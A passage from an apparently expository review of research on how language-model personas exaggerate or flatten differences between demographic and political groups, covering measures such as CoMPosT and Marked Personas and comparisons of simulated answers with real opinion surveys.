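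| | Average g | Standard deviation across topics | Median g |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 | 1.48 |

The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, averaged 0.59 and 0.76, with standard deviations of 2.19 and 1.75. All six models' averages are higher than the average for people, but the standard deviations are large, so the averages do not reliably indicate the result for any single topic.

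The values of g vary so much because calculating g means dividing by the real gap, which is sometimes tiny. On women's rights, Republicans and Democrats differed by only 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Respondents placed the Republican Party 0.91 points above the average Republican, so g was above 3. That one topic accounts for most of the human average. On half of the topics, people's g was between −0.1 and 0.5.

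The published values also describe beliefs about Republicans only, so the factor 1 + 2g doesn't measure how much the gap between the parties is exaggerated. Comparing the gaps directly is safer. On the nine questions with a seven-point scale, the real gap averaged 1.13 points. People placed the parties 1.52 points apart, and GPT-3.5's answers placed them 3.70 points apart. By this measure, people overstated the gap by about a third, while GPT-3.5 more than tripled it.

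But the comparison has a basic weakness, because respondents gave the real positions by placing themselves on the scale, whereas the models placed a party. A party's programme and politicians can be further from the centre than its average supporter, so a model could describe the party correctly and still appear to exaggerate. People answered the same question about the parties, so their g has this problem too, but the effect may be larger for models if their answers reflect more knowledge of party programmes than the average respondent has.

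Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that party placements are only a proxy for beliefs about party members. But the moral questions, which asked about typical liberals and conservatives, showed a similar amount of exaggeration. That supports the finding about people, though the proxy could still be a problem for models.

The age of the survey data may also inflate the models' results. The data combine answers from several decades, and the question on women's place in society ran from 1972 to 1998. A model asked the question without a year probably describes more recent parties, which are further apart. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, g was lower, at 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5, and negative for Llama 3 8B. Jeoung and colleagues had no human predictions to compare with these, but they found that some corrective prompts reduced a related measure of stereotyping.

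### Comparing like with like

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, made a closer comparison by asking 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans for their own views on six statements about environmentally friendly consumption, and to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. They also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer in the role of a typical member of each party. They calculated its position on a scale from 1 to 5 using the probabilities it gave to the options.

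| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| GPT-4o's average | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4o's error, in standard deviations | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Error in the other party's guesses, in standard deviations | 1.49 | 0.24 |

The real gap between the parties was 0.42 points, and GPT-4o's was 1.49, about three and a half times as large. In the formula, g was about 1.5 for Republicans and 1.0 for Democrats. This is clear exaggeration, and confusion between a party and its members can't explain it. GPT-4o's estimate for Republicans was much more accurate than Democrats' estimate, but its estimate for Democrats was less accurate than Republicans' estimate.

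After participants talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o playing a typical member of the other party, their guesses were closer to the truth by an average of 0.39 points. Democrats, who had been further off, improved more. Republicans also improved a little, even though GPT-4o's ratings for Democrats were less accurate than Republicans' own guesses, so its conversation may have been less extreme than its ratings.

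The wording of the task matters too, because playing a member of a group differs from predicting what the group will say. Zhao and colleagues tested both with abstract art and inkblots, which have no established meaning for any group. Some people wrote down what the images brought to mind, and others predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or introverts, would write. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks. The researchers measured how much the groups' answers differed by having the same two models guess, from the words alone, which of two groups an answer came from. Random guesses would be right half the time.

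GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, identified the party of real Republicans and Democrats from their own words 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. When people predicted what each party would write, it identified the party 65% of the time. For answers written by GPT-4o mini, the rate was 51% when the model played a party member and 90% when it predicted the party's answers. Llama as the judge found the same pattern, with 46% and 57% for people and 54% and 84% for GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the pattern isn't just due to GPT-4o mini recognising its own stereotypes more easily.

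GPT-4o mini produced a much sharper political stereotype than people did, but only when it described the parties from outside. The pattern was different for introverts and extroverts. When GPT-4o mini played them, its answers revealed the group at least 77% of the time, compared with 60% or less for real people. Both models also gave less varied answers than people in both tasks.

Zhao and colleagues call the models' predictions "stereotype hallucination" because the models predict differences that don't exist, rather than exaggerating real ones. Under the definition used for personas, this is distortion rather than caricature. The formula can't describe it either, because it multiplies the real gap, and any multiple of zero is zero. The human predictions also exceeded any difference the judges could detect in the real answers, but by much less.

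A persona may also take an outsider's view of the group even when the prompt asks for a member's view. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested for this with questions on which a group's members and outsiders are known to disagree. For example, partisans overestimate how willing the other party is to subvert democracy, so a convincing Republican persona has to rate Republicans as less willing to do so than Democrats rate them. The researchers found that existing ways of building personas didn't adequately reproduce such differences, but personas built from long, consistent life stories came closer.

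The evidence on newer models comes mainly from simulated surveys. Chen and colleagues included two Claude models in their 2026 benchmark. They found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. If we treat these figures as shares of variance and assume the models did not flatten variation within groups, the simulated gaps between groups must have been at least 3.7 times as large as the real ones, a g of about 1.3 or more.

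## Experiments on free text

A survey answer places a persona on a scale but doesn't show what the persona would talk about. A real person asked about cars might discuss fuel economy, while a caricature might bring up its own gender. Researchers can detect this by comparing texts to see which words and themes come up for a persona and how similar a hundred of its replies are. These comparisons can't show whether a persona's opinions match those of the group. A simulated conservative could write varied, relevant posts about guns and still take positions that few conservatives share, an error that researchers could detect only with answers from real conservatives.

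### How CoMPosT measures caricature

The *CoMPosT* measure counts a text as a caricature when it focuses on the persona's identity at the expense of the topic. To apply it, Cheng and colleagues have a model write three sets of texts. The prompts for a non-binary person commenting on cars in an online forum differ as follows.

| Set | Persona in the prompt | Topic in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | a non-binary person | cars |
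| Default-persona texts | a person | cars |
| Default-topic texts | a non-binary person | none |

The default-persona texts show how the model writes about cars when the prompt names no demographic group. The default-topic texts show what it writes as a non-binary person when the prompt names no topic.

The next step checks whether the persona changes the text at all. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier learns from 80% of the texts to tell the test texts from the default-persona texts, then sorts the remaining 20%. If it is right only about half the time, the persona has made no detectable difference and the texts can't be a caricature, but high accuracy alone doesn't prove that they are.

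To measure exaggeration, the researchers find the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic texts than in the default-persona texts, and the words for which the reverse is true. In this example, one list might include "identity" and the other "engine". Each word receives the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. The researchers then calculate how closely each text's embedding points along this axis, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The final score is

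score = (t − p) / (d − p),

where t, p and d are the average similarities of the test texts, the default-persona texts and the default-topic texts.

A score of 0 means the test texts lean towards the persona's words no more than anyone's comments on cars would, and a score of 1 means they lean as far as texts with no topic. If p is 0.1, d is 0.5 and t is 0.3, the score is 0.5.

The calculation uses no human writing, so it can show that a persona keeps returning to its identity, but not whether real members of the group do the same.

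### Which personas and topics scored worst

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-4 in 2023, so their scores are for an old model. They used 15 personas: five races or ethnicities, three genders, three ages, three political leanings and the neutral "person". The forum posts covered 30 pairs of topics, one general and one specific, such as cars and overcoming a fear of driving. In a second setting, an interview, the personas answered 30 contentious questions from Pew Research Center surveys. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination.

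The classifier distinguished every persona from the neutral one better than chance. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona, so accuracy was not useful for ranking them. The exaggeration scores varied more. In the forum, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. The highest-scoring personas in the interviews were the same, except that the 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. The personas of men and women had some of the lowest scores.

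Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most exaggeration, especially health. The researchers narrowed that topic in five steps, ending with a question about the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a dark period. Exaggeration scores fell as the topic became more specific. The pattern also held when they used the forum topics in the interview format and the interview topics in the forum format, so the format alone doesn't explain it.

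Writing about how to read guitar music, the non-binary persona described an empowering journey that "transcends the limits of gender" but said almost nothing about reading music, while the man persona praised a guide's step-by-step explanations.

Cheng and colleagues concede that a stereotyped text can still score low. With no topic in the prompt, GPT-4's woman persona enthused about a vacuum cleaner that made cleaning easier, yet women had low scores. This is partly because the persona end of the axis consists of whatever the model writes for that persona when the topic is open. For the man persona, the published examples are reviews of a smartphone and a laptop. If the same persona praises a Ford Mustang in a post about cars, the text needn't resemble those reviews, so it can score low even if it is a masculine cliché. A low score is therefore weak evidence of fidelity, especially for men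 and women.

### The choice of default and embedding

The neutral persona is not really neutral either. Cheng and colleagues note that English speakers often take "person" to mean a man, and that language models do the same. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) found the opposite in three versions of GPT-4, whose texts about "people" resembled texts about women, not men, in how favourably they portrayed their subjects. An older GPT-3 model didn't show this pattern. A persona close to a model's default will look free of caricature, and that persona can differ between models.

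The embedding determines which texts count as similar. Cheng and colleagues repeated the classification step with a different embedding model, and separately with a method that groups texts without using persona labels. Both checks gave broadly the same ranking of personas. They also removed each word from the axis in turn and confirmed that the word still lay closer to its own end. This suggests that the axis is coherent, but the size of a score still depends on the embedding.

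*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) counted words instead of using embeddings. It set White people and men as the default groups in advance, because American texts tend to mention race or gender only when someone belongs to another group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. A word counted as marked for Black women if it was significantly more common in their descriptions than in those of White people and also more common than in those of men, again by a significant margin.

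Most of the marked words were complimentary or neutral, so a filter for insults would miss them. They included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "heritage" or "culture" for several non-White groups.

This study did have human texts for comparison, because Black and White Americans had described themselves in response to similar prompts in earlier research. Words from published lists of racial stereotypes were more common in the models' descriptions than in the human ones. But the models used only inoffensive words from these lists, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. GPT-3.5 even used more words from the Black stereotype list for White personas than for Black ones. A word like "tall" is common in descriptions of all kinds of people, so results from a fixed list of stereotypes need careful interpretation.

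### Members' own accounts and outsiders' imitations

Wang and colleagues compared model and human writing on a much larger scale, with 3,200 participants in the United States. They studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (Llama 2 7B, Wizard Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) wrote 100 answers to each question from the perspective of a person of that identity living in America.

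For every identity, the researchers asked what it is like to be such a person in American society, along with two political questions. For each demographic category, they chose political topics on which its groups differ most, such as immigration and gun regulation for gender. In a labelling task, people and personas of different races also judged whether messages were offensive, and in a rewriting task, those of different genders rephrased gloomy messages more positively.

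To test whether a model writes like a member of a group or an outsider, the researchers first deleted words that name the identity. For each of the model's answers, they then found the most similar answer by a member and by an outsider, and compared the average distances. They also compared the average distances to all the answers in each group. They made both comparisons with embeddings and again with shared words and word pairs. Finally, they used ratings of the answers on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal, to compare the groups' averages and distributions.

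Applying six measures to four models gives 24 comparisons for the identity question and 48 for the two political questions combined. The table shows the number of comparisons in which a persona's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own accounts.

| Persona | Identity question (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
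| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |

On the political questions, the Generation Z and woman personas also resembled outsiders' imitations in more than half of the comparisons (27 and 26, respectively). When asked about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to training text, which often names a group but rarely identifies its author.

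The labelling and rewriting tasks showed no such effect. Neither the personas nor the real groups differed much on them, so the test had little to detect. Group personas are therefore less risky for such tasks, but naming a group also adds little.

The six measures all use the same answers, so the 23 results for the White persona are not independent, and the counts are weaker evidence than they look. Members' and outsiders' answers also often didn't differ significantly from each other, so a model could be closer to the outsiders by a margin that matters little in practice.

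Some participants may also have used chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of human answers to the identity question and judged that 6 of the 100 outsiders writing as non-binary people had probably used a language model, compared with 2 of the 100 non-binary participants. So had 8 of the outsiders writing as women, but none of the women themselves. These answers stayed in the data. A measure based on the single most similar human answer could easily select one of them, which would make the models seem more like outsiders than they are. Measures that average over all the answers are less affected.

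A model can sometimes predict a group's judgments despite having an outsider's view. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well people and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, predicted men's and women's judgments. People made larger errors about the other gender, particularly when women predicted men's judgments, while the model's error was similar for both. But a model could predict a group's judgments well and still describe the experience of belonging to it as an outsider would.

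### Measuring uniformity

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the answers within each identity varied, in four ways:

- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that occur in fewer than 5% of the other answers
- the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two answers
- the total variance of the embeddings
- how many points of the five-point scale the 100 answers cover.

On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did for every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five points. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. One non-binary participant instead described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary.

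The average cosine distance and the total variance are also mathematically the same quantity if all the embeddings have the same length. The count of scale points has a different weakness, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. GPT-3.5's instructions included example answers only for points 1, 3 and 5, which may have discouraged it from using 2 and 4. The finding doesn't depend on these ratings, however, because the word measure supports it without using them.

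Some of the uniformity probably has nothing to do with group personas. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and language model answers to an open survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.535 to one another, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. The models' answers were also longer and typically touched on four themes, while a human answer typically touched on one. A designer who reads a single simulated answer might find it rich and notice the lack of variety only after reading many.

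Wang and colleagues also tested whether prompts need group identities to produce a wide range of ideas. They compared demographic personas with astrological signs, personality types, political leanings and random five-sentence biographies. None of the four models needed demographic identities to reach its greatest variety, and in three of them the random biographies tended to produce the most.

### Personas with unusual views

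Uniformity is a more serious problem when a persona holds a view that is rare in its group, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call these personas incongruous in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. Such people are common. In Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who describe themselves as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

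Liu and colleagues used Pew surveys to select 60 views on politics, race and gender. They gave seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, a persona that combined a view with a group and asked for statements that this person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested view or its opposite. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The table shows the average share of statements that supported the requested view.

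| Topic | No group named | View typical of the group | View unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Averaged over the three topics, the models were 9.7 percentage points less likely to express the requested view when it was unusual for the group. Adding a group label that matched the view made almost no difference, but a conflicting label shifted the models towards the group's usual position, even though the prompt stated the persona's view outright. GPT-3.5 avoided the problem on gender and nearly avoided it on race, but in politics its success rate fell from 100% to 83.5%. It also produced the least varied statements of the seven models.

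Liu and colleagues adapted the *CoMPosT* exaggeration score for these statements, but applied it only to those that expressed the requested view. This excluded statements in which the model expressed the stereotypical view instead. The score was lower for unusual personas (0.114) than for typical ones (0.146), which seems to support the advice in *CoMPosT* to give personas several facets, though the exclusion weakens that evidence. The scored statements for unusual personas were also slightly less varied.

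Richer persona descriptions don't reliably help either. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that they made personas less distinct and often made the simulation less accurate. This is a different error from caricature, because it blurs differences that the extra detail was meant to bring out.

Multiple-choice tests can't replace free-text experiments. For each issue, Liu and colleagues compared the answer a model preferred in the original survey question with the side it argued more reliably in free text. The two matched only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

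### How the form of the prompt changes the result

If a group label makes a model more likely to stereotype, identifying the group less directly might reduce the effect. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine forms of prompt, combining three ways of assigning the role ("You are", "Think of" and an interview that the model continues) with three ways of signalling the group: a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", a list of categories and values, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Five open models released in 2024 and 2025 wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender.

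Lutz and colleagues counted marked words, as in *Marked Personas*, and measured how much the texts for each group varied. Non-binary personas scored worst on both measures, and Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did poorly. All three groups were also among the worst-scoring with GPT-4 in 2023. Surnames and the interview format reduced marked words in all five models and increased variety in three. OLMo 2 7B did best, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worst.

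The prompt's form could change the language of the reply. All the prompts were in English, but when they had the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", one model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas mainly in another language. When the interview format gave it the same information about race and gender, it always replied in English.

Lutz and colleagues treat any consistent difference between groups' self-descriptions as undesirable because they see little evidence that race or gender alone distinguishes how real people describe themselves. They didn't collect human texts to confirm this. Fewer marked words might also mean that the model failed to recognise the group. For example, given the surname Jeanbaptiste, which is associated with Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris.

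A survey test in the same study helps separate the two explanations. When the prompt stated race and gender, the interview format reduced the average distance between OLMo 2 7B's simulated opinions and real ones from 0.14 to 0.12. When the prompt used surnames, the distance was 0.14 in every format. This is some evidence that the interview format improves fidelity, while surnames may mostly make the group less visible.

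### Evidence from newer models

Experiments from 2026 use different tests, but suggest that uniformity and stereotyping persist in newer models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol personas that matched real survey respondents in sex, age, education and region. Two personas that shared all four traits picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 3.7% to 7.6% for two real people who shared them. For the older GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 51% to 93%. The answers were multiple choice, so these results don't show whether free text has become more varied.

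Uniformity can also occur without exaggeration, as with GPT-4o mini's Republican and Democratic personas in Zhao and colleagues' image experiment. A fix that only removes group stereotypes would not correct this uniformity.

Stereotypes may also fade for one kind of group and remain for another. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) examined AI companions with racial identities in GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5 9B and Ministral 14B. In one of the three, racial stereotypes were weaker but stereotypes about class and gender were not, and all three made female companions less aggressive and more submissive than male ones. The models' outputs mostly agreed on how companions from racial minorities should behave but differed more on the White companion, so a measure that uses White people as its default would compare each model with a different baseline.

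*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) had four recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rate their emotional reactions to news headlines while playing people of different races, genders and ages. Black personas reacted more negatively than White ones in 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, and the difference remained for headlines unrelated to race. Telling the models whether a headline was true changed the overall tone of their reactions but didn't remove the gap. The study compared personas with each other, so it shows a consistent difference but not whether the models exaggerate it. Testing for exaggeration would require Black and White readers' own reactions to the same headlines.

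## Comparisons with real opinion surveys

Opinion surveys provide real group members' answers to the same questions, which many of the text experiments lacked. Two detailed comparisons from 2026 both found that models exaggerate the difference between political parties, but one found too little variety within groups and the other found too much.

### The first comparisons

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of American demographic groups, using the probabilities that the models gave to the answer letters. The models matched some groups much better than others. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer in opinion to groups resembling the people who had rated answers during training. Telling a model which group to represent improved the match only somewhat.

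*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that simulated answers varied less than real ones. The relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions also differed from those in the survey data, and the results changed with prompt wording and model updates. Both studies used models now several generations old, so they can't show how current models behave.

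### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

Bang and colleagues gave newer models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three surveys. The first was the 14-question survey of online workers. The second consisted of 12 questions that 856 people answered in the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS), which is nationally representative. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. Two open models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B, simulated all three surveys, and GPT-6.1 Sol simulated the first.

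The researchers calculated four statistics for the simulated respondents and divided each by its value for real people:

- the gap between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's
- the standard deviation of answers within each party
- the share of variance that party explains
- the average strength of the correlation, ignoring its sign, between answers on different subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care.

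A ratio of 1 means the simulation matches real people. The last column of the table shows the human floor, the range that chance alone produces between two samples of real respondents.

| Ratio to real respondents | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between parties | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread within parties | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
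| Variance explained by party | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |
| Correlation between unrelated opinions | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |

Every model result is outside the human range, in the direction of caricature. Party explained such a high share of the variance in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers because the gap between the parties was 2.23 times its real size and the spread within them was 0.41 times. Variance depends on squares, so the variance between the parties was about 5 times its real size and the variance within them about a sixth, which made the ratio of the two about 30 times too large. If party explains 10% of the variance among real people, that ratio is 1 to 9, and multiplying it by 30 raises party's share to 77%. This increase of 7.7 times is approximate because the figures average over 14 questions, but it is close to the published 7.56.

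Qwen's error on the same survey was mostly exaggeration. Its gap was 1.84 times the real gap, while its spread was 0.91 times the real spread. But Qwen's personas often changed their answers when asked again, so much of that spread came from chance rather than from settled differences of opinion between personas. After the researchers adjusted the answers to match each party's real totals, Qwen's test-retest reliability was 0.52 of the human level. Gemma's personas were about as consistent as people, at 0.98, and GPT-6.1 Sol's were more consistent, at 1.38 before any adjustment.

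The excess correlation between unrelated opinions is a separate problem. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people form their opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged hold consistently liberal or conservative views. The simulated respondents resembled this smaller group. GPT-6.1 Sol's figure may be inflated because it answered all the questions in one reply, which made consistency easier, but the open models answered each question separately and still linked unrelated opinions too strongly.

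Checking the overall results wouldn't reveal this. When Bang and colleagues made the overall answers to each question match the real survey, the correlation ratio on the 14-question survey fell only from 1.73 to 1.54 for Qwen and from 2.80 to 2.43 for Gemma.

The open models also overreacted to information unrelated to group identity. In the survey about federal spending, some people first read a news item about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. Reading it shifted their support for related spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, while the same items shifted support among Qwen's personas by 0.64 and among Gemma's by 0.45. This suggests that exaggerated party differences may be one case of a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

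All three surveys are American and political. Chen and colleagues covered more attributes and countries, using the GSS and the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes. They calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap was 2.3 times the real one in the GSS and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, real education groups differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

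The typical figures probably overstate the problem, because each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, whereas the real figures came from the full surveys. In small groups, chance alone can produce a large difference between the highest and the lowest, and it also inflates the share of variance explained. Even if political views had no effect, dividing 100 respondents among seven political categories would explain about 6% of the variance on average. But chance can't account for the most extreme results. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers.

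### Simulating one identity at a time

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, mainly studied combined identities, but they first measured how models treat each identity alone. They used 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021, each with 67 to 128 questions. The prompt described a group and asked the model to distribute 1,000 hypothetical members across the answer options. They also asked about the average American to calculate how far each identity moved the model's answers.

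They call this movement "steering". It is the group shift defined for this topic, the difference between a group's distribution of answers and the whole population's. Their example is a question about how much people worry about paying their bills.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| People earning $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Group shift, in points | −22 | +3 | +19 |

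The total variation distance between the two distributions is 22 points. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, shifted its answers for high earners in roughly the right direction, but by 55 points, 2.5 times the real difference. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 23 points, but GPT-4o mini gave them exactly the same distribution as everyone else.

The next table shows the average size of the shifts for four attributes, again for GPT-4o mini.

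| Attribute | Real shift, in points | Simulated shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Political party | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Race | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Religion | 8.8 | 9.3 |

GPT-4o mini nearly doubled the shifts for gender and party but hardly changed the average size of those for race and religion. Among real people, religion made the largest difference on most topics, race on crime and the economy, and party only on the political surveys. But in GPT-4o mini's answers, party made the largest difference on 12 of the 15 topics, and it tended to do so in the other models' answers too.

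Random variation may explain part of the pattern in the table, because the averages are distances that haven't been corrected for noise. A distance can't be negative, so noise in either distribution tends to enlarge a small shift. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated one survey, two runs of the same prompt differed by 11.9 points on average, which is more than the simulated shift for gender. In the human data, two random halves of the same group differed by 7.9 points on average, and the error is greatest for small groups, such as Jewish or mixed-race respondents. Noise could therefore make weak attributes look exaggerated and also inflate the real shifts for race and religion.

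The average size of the shifts can be accurate even when the individual shifts are not. Shifts that are too large on some questions can offset shifts that are too small on others, and a shift of the right size can be in the wrong direction.

Within groups, GPT-4o mini's answers were more spread out than real people's. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and rises as answers spread more evenly. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69. For single identities, the entropy of the simulated answers was on average 0.18 higher than that of the real ones. About half of this excess disappeared when the researchers removed the option of refusing to answer, which GPT-4o mini had used too often.

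Rennard and Xypolopoulos call this result "a hedge, not a caricature". The phrase fits the variety within groups, which GPT-4o mini overstated and a caricature usually understates. But the model still caricatured the differences between groups by exaggerating the shifts for gender and party.

### Too little variety or too much?

The two studies largely agree on party. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found shifts about 1.8 times too large, and Bang and colleagues found gaps 1.4 to 2.2 times too large. The studies conflict on variety within groups, which may be partly due to how each measured it. Bang and colleagues used standard deviation, which depends on how far apart the answers are on the scale, while entropy ignores the order of the options.

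Suppose half a group chooses 1 on a seven-point scale and the other half chooses 7, while a model divides its answers evenly among 3, 4 and 5. The model's answers have higher entropy than the group's (1.10 versus 0.69) but a lower standard deviation (about 0.8 versus 3). A model that avoids extreme answers can therefore appear to hedge when measured by entropy and to flatten the group's opinions when measured by standard deviation.

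The studies also elicited opinions differently. Bang and colleagues simulated one person at a time, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked for a whole group's distribution. Meister and colleagues had found that language models describe a group's distribution of opinions more accurately than they simulate it. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the distributions post-trained models stated were consistently more accurate than the probabilities they gave to the answer letters.

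Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they tried both single answers and stated probabilities on the same four models. They measured the distance between the real and simulated distributions for the whole population with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On the GSS, the distance was 0.056 to 0.090 when each persona gave one answer, and 0.011 to 0.023 when the model stated probabilities. But demographic attributes still explained too much of the variance in the simulated responses. For Sonnet 4.6, the share they explained was typically 8 percentage points too high with single answers and 10 points too high with stated probabilities.

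A better match to the overall distribution of answers therefore doesn't prevent exaggerated group differences. Party could be identified far more often from GPT-4o mini's predictions about abstract images than from its answers in the role of a party member. This also suggests that describing a group from outside can exaggerate a stereotype.

However, an attribute can explain too much of the variance even when the model hedges. Suppose an attribute explains 5% of the variance among real people and 15% in a simulation with the same total variance. The variance within groups falls from 95% to 85% of the total, which reduces the standard deviation within groups by only about 5%. If the model also spreads its answers slightly too widely, answers within groups can vary as much as real ones or more, while the differences between groups remain too large.

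The type of question matters too. A model that gives a moderately spread distribution for every question will hedge where people agree and flatten where they are divided. Hu and colleagues found a related pattern in a benchmark that combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. For one question, their score is

score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from an even split to people),

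where both distances are total variation distances. If 90% of people agree and 10% disagree, while a model gives 60% and 40%, the distances are 0.30 and 0.40 and the score is 25. In practice, the researchers averaged the second distance over each dataset, because it is zero when people are evenly divided.

Of 45 models, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than predicting an even split. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and stated distributions for post-trained ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

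Differences between models must account for some of the conflict. Qwen and Gemma are similar in size and had the same prompts and readout, yet on the 14-question survey Qwen's spread within parties was 0.91 times the real spread and Gemma's was 0.56 times. Rennard and Xypolopoulos published dispersion results only for GPT-4o mini. They also tested GPT-5.5 on two of the surveys, and its errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o mini's, but the smaller errors don't show whether it still hedged.

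Neither study applied the other's readout and measure of variety to its own models, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown. A useful test would collect both individual answers and stated distributions from one current model on one set of questions, then calculate the entropy and standard deviation of each. Researchers would also need to correct for noise before investigating why models exaggerate party differences more than racial ones.

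### Which opinions go together

The conditioning method can also determine whether a model flattens or hedges. Williams and colleagues compared OpinionGPT, which was trained on groups' own writing, with ordinary persona prompts. Both used Phi-3 Mini, a small model from 2024. For each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, each method produced 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions.

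OpinionGPT's distributions were closer to the real ones for eight of the ten groups. Its answers often varied more than real people's, while the prompted personas' answers varied too little and were sometimes all the same. For liberals and conservatives, both methods' answers varied too little.

The researchers then tested whether the same opinions went together in the simulated and real data. For each pair of questions with ordered answers, they correlated the ten groups' average answers to see, for instance, whether groups that valued family more also respected authority more. They then compared the simulated correlations with the real ones across all these pairs. Perfect agreement would give a result of 1.

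| | Individual questions | Questions grouped into 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Two random halves of the real respondents | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Real averages shuffled at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |

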